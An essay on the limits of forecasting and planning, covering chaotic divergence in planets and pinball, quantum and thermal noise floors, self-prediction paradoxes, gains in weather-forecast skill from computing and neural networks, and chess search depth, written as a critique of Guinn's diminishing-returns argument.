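Predicting the motion of the planets was the great success of Laplace's day. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found evidence that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would take about 23 Lyapunov times, or 115 million years, to grow as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By then nobody could predict which part of its orbit the Earth would be in. Real models are reliable for a few tens of millions of years at most, because they have other errors as well.

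These gains are logarithmic too, but one more digit of precision extends the forecast by more time than our species has existed. People planning space missions or predicting eclipses for the next century can ignore this chaos. For a gas, by contrast, twenty more digits would extend the forecast of its molecules by less than two nanoseconds. Chaos therefore limits a planner more when the Lyapunov time is short compared with the length of the plan.

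### What remains predictable after the path is lost

The horizon in the formula applies to a system's exact path. Other facts about the system can stay predictable for much longer. The paths of molecules in a gas become unpredictable almost immediately, yet an engineer can predict tomorrow's pressure in a sealed cylinder if she knows the temperature. Similarly, astronomers can't predict where the Earth will be in its orbit in 200 million years, but they think the planets are unlikely to collide or leave the solar system in the next few billion years.

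For the logistic map with μ equal to 4, mathematicians know the long-run distribution of values exactly. For nearly every starting value, about 20 percent of the values in the sequence fall below 0.1 and about 20 percent fall above 0.9. A forecaster who cannot predict the millionth value can therefore still give accurate probabilities for where it will fall.

Anyone could find that pattern by watching the sequence for long enough, so it is the baseline, and knowing it does not extend the forecast horizon. Understanding the rule becomes useful when something changes. Suppose someone alters Guinn's map so that it subtracts 1 instead of 1.9. An observer relying on past frequencies would expect the values to keep scattering between −2 and 2. A forecaster who knows the rule can work out that values starting from 0.5 will soon settle into alternating between 0 and −1, and she can predict them indefinitely.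 Guinn is right that better measurement barely improves the predicted range of x, but in this case a better model would improve it greatly.

Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics are not always predictable either. A system may be non-stationary, meaning that its long-run pattern itself changes unpredictably. It may also be multistable, with several possible patterns of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it follows. Even then, some regularities may survive, such as the way a turbulent fluid spreads its energy between large and small eddies. They think a superintelligence might find such regularities that people have missed, but they don't think it could recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

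### How small can the first error be?

Under the logarithmic law, each new digit of precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasters could see if they could keep improving their instruments forever. In the physical world, they eventually reach a scale at which they can't reduce the error any further.

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works this out for a simplified pinball machine. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The ball bounces off the discs without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it among them for as long as possible.

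The error grows with each bounce as follows:

1. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d. It hits the curved disc at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least d/R, where R is the radius of the disc.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the change in the ball's direction is twice as large, at least 2d/R.
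3. The ball then travels at least a distance L, the gap between the discs. By the time it arrives, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it is 244 million times larger. An initial error of one ångström has become 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so a ball forecast to hit the middle of the next disc may miss it altogether.

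Equipment would limit most players long before they reached this limit. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, they could predict three or four bounces. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces if it designed better cameras or had the parts made more precisely. With the same camera and machine, it would do no better than any competent physicist.

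Heninger also infers from this a limit on how well anyone can play. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that good players keep the ball out of the chaotic region, which Heninger acknowledges. This objection concerns his claim about skill, and the calculation of the ball's path still stands.

Heninger attributes the one-ångström limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its momentum becomes. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows a much smaller error. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the smallest possible uncertainty for a 160-gram billiard ball that rolls a metre in one second. Fixing the ball's starting position more precisely makes its sideways speed less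 certain, so it could drift further off course as it rolls. The best compromise between these two sources of error leaves an uncertainty of 5.1 × 10^(−17) metres at the next collision, about two million times smaller than an atom. If Heninger's ball started with that error, its path would be predictable for about 21 bounces.

But heat produces an error of about the size that Heninger assumed. At room temperature, the cue and the ball both jiggle. By the standard formula for heat motion, a 160-gram ball has a random sideways speed of about 1.6 × 10^(−10) metres per second, so in one second it drifts about the width of an atom. This drift is three million times the quantum error. A sensitive enough instrument could measure it after the ball had left the cue, so it isn't a limit in principle. But to predict the drift beforehand, a forecaster would have to know the motions of a vast number of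 molecules.

Guinn's case is stronger here than he makes it, because both kinds of noise set in at scales far larger than the Planck length. He adds 25 digits of precision below one ångström, but quantum uncertainty would leave a billiard ball only the first six. If a billiard ball could follow his map, its horizon would be about 75 steps instead of 153, which is about 1.5 times the horizon at one ångström rather than three times.

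The limit also depends on the size of the objects. Albrecht and Phillips modeled each system as a crowd of balls and estimated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty decides which ball hits which. Their estimates were about 25 collisions for bumper cars, about 8 for billiard balls, and less than one for molecules of air and water. On these figures, an air molecule's path stops being definite before its first collision, although Laplace held that the path was as regular as a planet's.

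Even a perfect solution of the quantum equations for Heninger's machine would give only the probability of finding the ball in each place. As he describes it, the ball becomes a small packet of possible positions. The packet's centre follows the ordinary path, and its width grows at the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. A packet that starts the size of an atom is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces and covers the whole board after one or two more. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing beyond these probabilities can be known beforehand, so at this point the world has stopped being deterministic.

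It is less clear how often this noise affects human affairs. Albrecht and Phillips argue that it decides the outcome of an ordinary coin toss. Nerve signals vary in their timing by about a thousandth of a second, which they attribute to the jostling of molecules in the nerve cells. In their example, that variation is enough to turn the coin by half a rotation. But the coin in the example is only a centimetre wide and spins more than 600 times a second. A coin spinning 40 times a second would turn only about 3 percent of a rotation further in the same time. They offer the calculation as a plausibility argument, and it is hardly more than that. Heninger and Johnson say that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies noise from atoms enough to affect behaviour, though they find it plausible for some behaviour.

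### Forecasters inside the world they forecast

So far the forecaster has observed the system from outside. A real forecaster is part of the world, which causes difficulties unrelated to chaos or poor instruments. These difficulties would remain even in a deterministic world whose present state someone had measured exactly.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not completely predict its own future, even if it obeyed fixed laws. It would need a full and current description of itself, including the part doing the calculation. Writing the description changes the machine, so the description is out of date as soon as the machine finishes it. The machine can still predict itself roughly, and the argument does not rule out a second machine that predicts the first one completely.

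Popper also applied this idea to knowledge. Anyone who could predict in detail what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. Since discoveries change history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. His argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery, but not predicting that someone will make one, or roughly when. For example, engineers can expect cheaper batteries without knowing how they will work.

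In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, looked at what happens when a forecaster tells people the prediction. Suppose an observer examines a woman's brain and predicts what she will choose for lunch. If he tells her, her brain changes, because she now has a belief she didn't have when he examined it. His prediction may have been right as long as he kept it to himself, but she would not necessarily have been right to accept it. An extreme case is a simple machine that lights up green when someone enters the prediction "red", and red when someone enters "green". An observer who knows the wiring can foresee how it will respond to either prediction, but he can't enter one that will come true.

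A forecaster can often get around this by allowing for the reaction. Suppose a road will have a 40-minute delay if nobody announces a forecast, and every three minutes of announced delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the actual delay by one minute. An announcement of 40 minutes would be wrong, because the delay would drop to about 27. An announcement of 30 minutes would shorten the delay by 10 minutes, to the 30 announced.

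In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result. Any device that answers questions about the universe it is in will get at least one question with a definite answer wrong, however much information it has and however fast it computes. The proof resembles asking a device to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?", since either answer will be false. Wolpert also showed that two devices can't both be infallible about each other if people can set them up independently. Otherwise two rock-paper-scissors players could each always foresee and beat the other's move, which is impossible.

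Wolpert's theorem rules out omniscience, but it implies very little about how good a forecaster can be. It guarantees that the device gets at least one question wrong, and that question may not matter to anyone. It sets no limit in time or distance, and it applies to statements about the past and present as well as the future. A device subject to the theorem could still predict the weather a century ahead, if nothing else prevented it.

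### Systems with no shortcut to their future

The last obstacle is that there may be no quick way, or no general way at all, to answer some questions about a system's future. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described simple moving systems that can act as computers. The digits of a single particle's position store all the data, and the particle's motion carries out the program. Predicting whether the particle will ever enter a certain region then amounts to predicting whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program.

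This is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, because even a forecaster who knows the starting point exactly has no method that always works. But it applies only to questions about whether something will *ever* happen. A forecaster can still find where the particle will be after a million steps by computing each step. Moore's systems also store information in arbitrarily fine digits of a position, so noise in a real machine would soon destroy that information.

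Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, proposed in the 1980s that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no way of finding out what they will do is much quicker than going through every step. One of his favourite examples, Rule 30, determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Wolfram's evidence that such systems have no shortcut is mostly that people have looked for one without success, which is weaker than a proof.

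A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. The logistic map with μ equal to 4 is chaotic, yet an exact formula gives its millionth value without calculating the 999,999 before it. When Angelidis and colleagues tested the formula, it had practically the same forecast horizon as the step-by-step calculation, because it doubles the starting error once for every step it skips. A shortcut can therefore save steps without reducing the number of digits the forecaster needs. With Rule 30, by contrast, she can write down the starting row exactly, but as far as anyone knows she still has to work through the steps.

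Her returns from computing are then much better than logarithmic. The pattern gets wider as it goes, so working out ten times as many rows takes about a hundred times as many operations. A computer ten thousand times faster would let her see a hundred times as far ahead. She has to finish before the system gets there, which is easy when the system is slow, like a planet, or when she can leave out most of its detail. If she can't leave anything out, and the system already runs as fast as any computer could simulate it, she will learn what it does no sooner than someone watching it.

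## How much further ahead has more computing let us forecast the weather?

Weather is the best-measured test of Guinn's claim, because forecasters have checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades, while their computers have become millions of times faster. Nobody can follow every molecule of air, so a forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks several kilometres wide. It starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each block, uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

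### A day per decade

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been in 2005. Computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each extra day of foresight has come with about a hundred times more computing.

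Forecasters usually measure skill by anomaly correlation. They subtract what is normal for the date from maps of the forecast and the actual weather, then calculate how closely the remaining patterns match. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated patterns score about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful as long as it scores at least 0.6. This is slightly stricter than requiring it to beat the historical average, because a forecast that varies as much as the real weather does that once it scores above about 0.5.

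*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that the world's best forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), stayed useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Computing grew tenfold every five years, or about a millionfold over those thirty years. If foresight had grown in proportion, forecasts would reach seven million days ahead, or about 19,000 years.

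Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, instead measured the accuracy of forecasts made a fixed number of days ahead. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its three-day forecasts of daily high and low temperatures were off by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. The average error fell by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, and by much the same amount for every forecast from three to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement has required exponentially more computing, which is the pattern Guinn describes.

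By their fitted lines, each extra day ahead adds about half a degree to the error, so forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy takes roughly thirty times more computing. Bauer and colleagues' figures imply a hundred times more. The two estimates use different measures of skill, but in both the returns are far less than proportional. Even so, by the same fitted lines, NOAA's seven-day forecast in 2017 missed by about 5 °F, less than its three-day forecast had in 1972.

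Satellites, forecasting models and mathematical methods also improved steadily over the same decades, so any of them would also correlate well with the falling errors. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link with computing is causal because forecasters test its effect directly, for example by letting a calculation run for longer than it normally could. Such tests show that more computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole third of a degree. Bauer and colleagues consider the contributions hard to separate. A more accurate model agrees better with observations, so forecasters can feed more observations into it, which improves the forecast again.

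ECMWF made forecasts for many years with a fixed version of its forecasting system from 2006 and 2007, so that changes to the model could not affect the results. From 2001 onwards, the fixed system's anomaly correlation rose by only about 1.5 percent per decade, most likely because observations improved. Better observations alone therefore seem to have helped fairly little in that period. Forecasters also needed better models and methods, and computers that could run them.

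Some of the computing went to things that were never likely to extend the forecast by much. Forecasting centres now run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, to judge how confident to be. According to Thompson and colleagues, this can multiply the computing by 50 to 100. Much of the rest went to dividing the atmosphere into smaller blocks. Halving the blocks' size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing, and ECMWF's blocks shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By that rule, this change alone required about 12,000 times more computing.

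### Why finer detail may stop helping

Under the logarithmic law, each tenfold cut in the starting error adds the same number of days to a forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought the gains might be smaller for the atmosphere. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids that obey fixed laws are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Any starting error above zero, however small, would make the forecast fail within a fixed time.

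His reason was that air moves on many scales at once, from weather systems thousands of kilometres wide to gusts of a few metres. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. A mistake about a gust soon spoils the forecast of a cloud, then of a thunderstorm, and eventually of a whole weather system. Guinn's squaring map doesn't have this multi-scale butterfly effect, because it has only one variable.

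A set of lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) condenses the argument into a short calculation. Let k be the number of eddies that fit into a given distance, so that a larger k means smaller eddies, and let E(k) be the energy of the wind at that scale. The time that an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is roughly

t(k) = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2).

In many turbulent flows, energy falls off with scale as k^(−5/3). Putting that into the formula gives a time proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the eddies doubles k, which multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

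Suppose a forecaster gains one extra day by measuring and modelling eddies half as large as before. The next halving gains her 0.63 of a day, the one after that 0.40, and the next 0.25. If she continued forever, her total gain would be

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days.

Infinite precision would therefore extend the forecast only 2.7 times as much as the first halving. The table compares this with the logarithmic law, using the rule that each halving takes eight times the computing.

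| Halvings | Computing multiplied by | Total gain if every halving adds a day | Total gain if each adds 0.63 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 2 | 64 | 2 days | 1.63 days |
| 5 | 33,000 | 5 days | 2.43 days |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 10 days | 2.68 days |
| 20 | 1.2 billion billion | 20 days | 2.70 days |

After five halvings she already has 90 percent of everything she could ever gain.

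The result depends on how steeply the energy falls off. If it falls as k^(−3), errors take the same time to spread at every scale, each halving adds a full day, and the logarithmic law holds again. If it falls more steeply, later halvings add more than earlier ones and there is no limit. Zhang and colleagues say it remains unclear how such idealised models relate to the real atmosphere, but that most researchers accept that some limit very likely exists. They add that there is increasing evidence that errors in weather features up to a few hundred kilometres across grow much as they do in the k^(−5/3) case. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, researchers accept Lorenz's theory more widely than the particular model behind it.

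Errors in the large-scale pattern may also matter more in practice than small eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors may often spoil regional forecasts without any errors spreading up from the smallest scales. If they are right, forecasters can still gain by measuring the large-scale pattern better before they reach Lorenz's limit.

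### The two-week estimate

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the idea that forecasts can't reach beyond two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, although people often credit Lorenz's 1969 paper. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and the two-week limit was an extrapolation from that doubling time.

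Zhang and colleagues tested the figure with a far better model, the one ECMWF was using for its daily forecasts. They picked six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran ten 20-day forecasts from each. The ten forecasts started from slightly different states of the atmosphere, with differences about as large as forecasters' real uncertainty about that state. They then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large. Both times, they measured how long the ten forecasts took to become as different from one another as the weather on randomly chosen days. Because every run used the same model, they were in effect assuming that the model was perfect.

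With present-day uncertainty, forecasts of large weather systems in the middle latitudes had skill for around ten days. Cutting the starting error tenfold extended that by up to five days, to about fifteen. Forecasts of thunderstorms and other small features had much less room for improvement. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues also looked at a cold spell that hit northern Europe in early January 2016. One forecast, run from fifteen days beforehand with a tiny change to its starting point, had northern Europe slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold. In reality, northern Europe was cold and most of the United States was near normal or slightly warm. In a statement from his university, Penn State, Zhang said the team believed they had found the limit, which was about two weeks on average.

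Meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because it ignores model error. Sun et al. (2020) answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, which is how far ahead anyone could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements. That is correct by definition, but the experiment uses a computer model to represent the atmosphere. If errors grow faster or slower in the real atmosphere than in the model, the real limit will differ from the estimate.

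We also can't tell from one tenfold cut whether the next would add another five days or almost nothing. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from simulations that start with much smaller errors. In two physics-based models, the tiniest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and shrinking them further brought diminishing returns, as Lorenz's argument implies. This fits Guinn's claim that local forecasts will never get past 15 or 16 days, although the estimate from Zhang and colleagues applies to large weather systems, not to the rain in one town.

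Forecasters can see further ahead when they ask less detailed questions. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for storms and other high-impact weather, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. They say forecasters can predict the sea-surface temperatures of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, three to four months ahead. A farmer deciding what to plant may care more about whether the season will be dry than whether it will rain on a given day.

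### Forecasts without the equations

In 2023, researchers showed that neural networks could forecast the weather without being given the laws of physics. Two of the first successful networks were Google DeepMind's GraphCast and a rival, Pangu-Weather. Their developers trained them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining old observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Repeatedly feeding its output back in extends the forecast as far as the user likes.

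*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks of this kind have outperformed the best physics-based models for up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Training takes a lot of computing, as did producing ERA5, so the networks still depend on decades of conventional forecasting. But each additional forecast now takes far less computing and is more accurate. One method needed a hundred times more computing for each extra day, but a better method can need less.

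Researchers had also overestimated how much data such a method would need. They had assumed it would search the records for a day that closely resembled today and predict that the weather would develop as it did then. One estimate was that this would take about 10^30 years of records, but the networks needed only about forty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say this is partly because a network learns a smooth rule for how weather changes instead of looking for the nearest match, and can apply what it has learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

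But the forecast horizon hardly moved. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather stayed useful for 9.3 days by the usual threshold of 0.6, close to the ten days that Zhang and colleagues had reported for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claimed a much larger gain. They left GraphCast as it was and looked for better starting points, using 732 starting times that covered every day of 2020 at twelve-hour intervals. For each one, they did the following:

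1. They ran GraphCast for two days from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere.
2. They compared the forecast with what had actually happened.
3. They worked backwards through the network to find how a small change to each starting value would affect the total error.
4. They adjusted all the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.
5. They lengthened the forecast by three days at a time and carried on adjusting, up to a limit of 14 days.

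At ten days, the squared error was 86 percent lower on average than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, so the typical error was about 63 percent smaller. Each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 percent. For a subset of 61 starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

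Forecasters could not have found these improved starting points at the time, because the second step needs a record of the weather they were trying to predict. There is also no general correction they could apply to future forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim averaged all their adjustments and added the average to the usual starting points, errors fell by only 1 to 2 percent.

They present the result as proof that such starting points exist. Their adjustments were about as large as the errors in ordinary estimates of the atmosphere. Their version of GraphCast uses grid cells about 110 kilometres wide, too coarse to include small eddies. They reason that if errors in small eddies ruined every large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting point on such a grid should lead to a good forecast a month later. They take the result as a sign that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on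 the large-scale pattern.

But adjusting the starting point can also improve a forecast by offsetting the model's own errors. If GraphCast tends to move storms east too quickly, for example, starting a storm slightly too far west would improve the forecast, even though the starting point would be less accurate. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted starting points. Its error fell by at most 21 percent, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62 percent. The test was a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of the two starting moments and has a finer grid. Still, a more accurate starting point should help any good model, and most of GraphCast's improvement did not appear in Pangu-Weather.

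In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then did the reverse. They kept ERA5's starting points and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight and separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. A small adjustment, which added 90,112 adjustable numbers to the network, cut the ten-day error by 86 percent, about as much as changing the millions of values in the starting point had. Adding just 1,536 numbers cut it by 71 percent. When they adjusted both the starting point and the model, they could shift nearly all of the correction from one to the other with little effect on the forecast. They therefore couldn't tell from a good fit to the weather that followed whether the error came from the starting data or the model.

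They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting point. They accepted the change only if it improved both networks' forecasts, and otherwise put the correction into GraphCast. Over ten days, the new starting points alone reduced GraphCast's average error by 31 percent, compared with 79 percent without the check. Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21 percent, compared with 14 percent before. With corrections to both the starting points and GraphCast, GraphCast's error still fell by 75 percent. Much of GraphCast's earlier improvement had apparently come from starting points that compensated for its faults, rather than from better data.

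Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain that their thirty-day result shows a longer limit to predictability. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments fit the peculiarities of one stretch of weather and wouldn't help forecast another. Checking the adjustments with a second network can't rule this out, because both networks learned from ERA5 and may share its mistakes. For now, their work gives good reason to doubt that anyone knows how much of today's forecast error comes from measurement, but it doesn't overturn the two-week estimate.

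### What the networks leave out

Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that the neural network Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect. Very small errors grow extremely fast at first in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at the same moderate rate as larger ones. Vonich and Hakim found similar behaviour in GraphCast, where errors double about once a day. If errors grew at that rate no matter how small they were, every tenfold cut in the starting error would add about 3.3 days to GraphCast's forecast of its own simulated weather, without limit.

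Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this failing and the networks' surprising accuracy both come from coarse training data. ERA5 doesn't resolve small eddies, and developers usually train the networks to jump 6 to 24 hours at a time. A network can learn the average effect of small, fast motions on the large-scale pattern without representing the motions themselves, so it can avoid their fast-growing errors.

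They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using twelve networks that differed only in their training data. The network trained on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced times, made the best forecasts of those variables and had no butterfly effect. Another network, trained on every variable at every time step, reproduced something like the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

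Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather, because its developers had released four versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with 1-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it, closer to the way they grow in physics-based models. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simplified atmosphere. The 1-hour version runs 24 times for each day of the forecast, so its own mistakes have many more chances to build up. It also generated too much variation at the smallest scales, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call a warning sign. They don't claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

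They found further evidence by training networks to run the weather backwards. One network reproduced past weather usefully for 6.5 days. A physics-based model run in reverse breaks down almost at once, because friction, which damps small disturbances in a forward run, rapidly amplifies them. The network's success suggests that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

### Is the missing butterfly effect a fault?

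Chen and colleagues compared four newer systems, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the systems struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors and that future ones will need better physical constraints.

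Their evidence for the second point is thin. They used a single starting date, in June 2021. In three of the four systems, the small-scale differences between forecasts were already as large as they would ever get when the comparison began, so the test could not have shown rapid growth. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, started with small enough differences. It showed no rapid growth, but the scale in question was close to the finest it can represent.

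In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the effect's absence isn't necessarily a deficiency, since large-scale motions may mostly determine how predictable the atmosphere is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that whether it is a deficiency depends on the model's purpose. Leaving out the small scales helps with forecasting the large-scale pattern several days ahead, but it is a fault in a model that should represent how the atmosphere works, especially over the long periods that climate researchers study. They also ask whether this omission helps explain why the networks poorly predict extremes that have no precedent in their training data.

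They seem right that one answer won't fit every use. A network that ignores small eddies can still give a good single best guess for next Thursday, but it could badly misjudge how likely a flood is. If errors grow too slowly in a network, a set of its forecasts will agree with one another too closely, and the person relying on them will be too confident. For the same reason, we can't use a network without the butterfly effect to work out whether the real atmosphere has a limit. Its forecasts have to beat the historical average for real weather, and so far they stop being useful after about the same time as other forecasts.

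### What better modelling has bought

Better modelling has mostly made forecasts more accurate within the existing horizon, with much less computing per forecast, and got more information from the same measurements. That extra information matters for Guinn's argument because it means a clever enough method can improve a forecaster's data as well as her model.

Until the late 1990s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were clearly worse than those for the Northern because the Southern has fewer weather stations, although satellites were already passing over both. In 1997 ECMWF adopted four-dimensional variational assimilation, which searches for the starting state whose short-range forecast best fits all the observations made over a period of hours. Bauer and colleagues credit this approach with a breakthrough in the use of satellite data, and after 1999 the two hemispheres' forecast scores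 converged.

Forecasters can also use good models to find where more precise measurements would be worth having. In February 2014, ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong. Researchers traced the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its actual weather, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Measuring the whole world more precisely would have been a much more expensive way to get the same improvement.

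Hurricane forecasts have improved because of all of this, including the faster computers. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2016, five-day forecasts of the paths of Atlantic storms had smaller errors than two-day forecasts had in 1990. This gave people on the coast three more days to prepare, though meteorologists still couldn't forecast the weather three weeks ahead.

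## How much does searching more possible moves improve a plan?

A planner has to compare many futures, one for each choice she could make, while a weather forecaster has only one to work out because she can't change the weather. Guinn's second argument is based on how fast a planner's possible futures multiply, and it doesn't depend on chaos.

Suppose a planner has b options at every step, where b is called the branching factor, and wants to look d steps ahead. There are b possible futures after one step, b × b after two, and b^d after d. With ten options at every step, looking six steps ahead means examining a million futures, and a computer ten times faster can look one step further in the same time. In general, multiplying the amount of computation by C adds ln(C)/ln(b) steps, so search depth grows with the logarithm of computation.

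### Search depth in chess

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. If a program examines every move, every reply and so on, a million times more computing lets it look about four turns further ahead, two for each player.

Good programs avoid most of this work. Suppose a program is considering a move for White and finds that Black could reply by winning White's queen. It can reject the move without examining Black's other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, works best when the program examines the strongest moves first. The program then examines only about the square root of the original number of positions, so a million times more computing lets it search about 8 half-moves deeper.

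Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad. According to the developers of Stockfish, the free chess program that Guinn used, a program that examined every move would not get past a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves. Stockfish skips more than 90 percent of the moves. Its developers measure the effect by calculating an effective branching factor, which is the dth root of the number of positions the program examines to reach a depth of d half-moves. For Stockfish 15.1, this factor falls to about 1.5 at a depth of 50.

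Searching deeper from there takes even less work than that average suggests. In a search of the starting position reported on Stockfish's *Useful data* page, Stockfish 17 had examined 631,058 positions by depth 20 and about 423 million by depth 50, so each extra half-move in that range multiplied the work by only 1.24 on average. *Branching Factor of top engines*, a 2013 post on a computer-chess forum, gives a figure of 1.86, measured in a similar way, for Houdini 3, the leading program at the time.

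| Work multiplied by, per extra half-move | Where the figure comes from | Half-moves added by a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Examining every legal move | 4 |
| 5.9 | Ideal alpha-beta pruning | 8 |
| 2 | Slightly worse than Houdini 3 in 2013 | 20 |
| 1.5 | Stockfish 15.1, average down to depth 50 | 34 |
| 1.24 | Stockfish 17, between depths 20 and 50 | 64 |

Guinn is right about the shape, because in every row each further millionfold increase adds the same number of half-moves. But clever pruning has made that number many times larger. Pruning also makes the search less thorough, so Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a program examining every move would have found at a much lower depth.

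### Guinn's experiment

Guinn generated 100 different mid-game positions by having Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopping each game after 20 moves. Stockfish then chose a move in each position at a series of levels, each allowing it to examine twice as many board positions as the one before. For comparison, he ran a search of 2^34 (about 17 billion) board positions, which took around four hours, and treated the three best moves it found as a "Gold Standard".

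*Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports that disagreement with this standard fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to pick the best move after examining 2^23 (about 8 million) board positions as after 2^30 (about a billion). Beyond about 2^19 (half a million), each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5 percent of the time. The paper presents this as evidence of diminishing returns and cites a similar 2005 finding by Steenhuisen.

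The first curve had to level off, because agreement with the reference cannot exceed 100 percent. A program that already plays nearly as well as the reference has almost no room to improve on this measure. Guinn also used Stockfish to produce the reference, so he was measuring how soon Stockfish agrees with its own longer search.

The second measure has a different problem, which is that it counts every change of move, whether or not the new move is better. At 5 percent per doubling, the seven doublings from 2^23 to 2^30 would have produced about 35 changes across the 100 positions, yet agreement with the reference did not improve. Most of the changes must have either replaced one acceptable move with another or made about as many choices worse as they made better. The experiment is also too small to show whether the rate stays constant, since 5 percent of 100 positions is only five.

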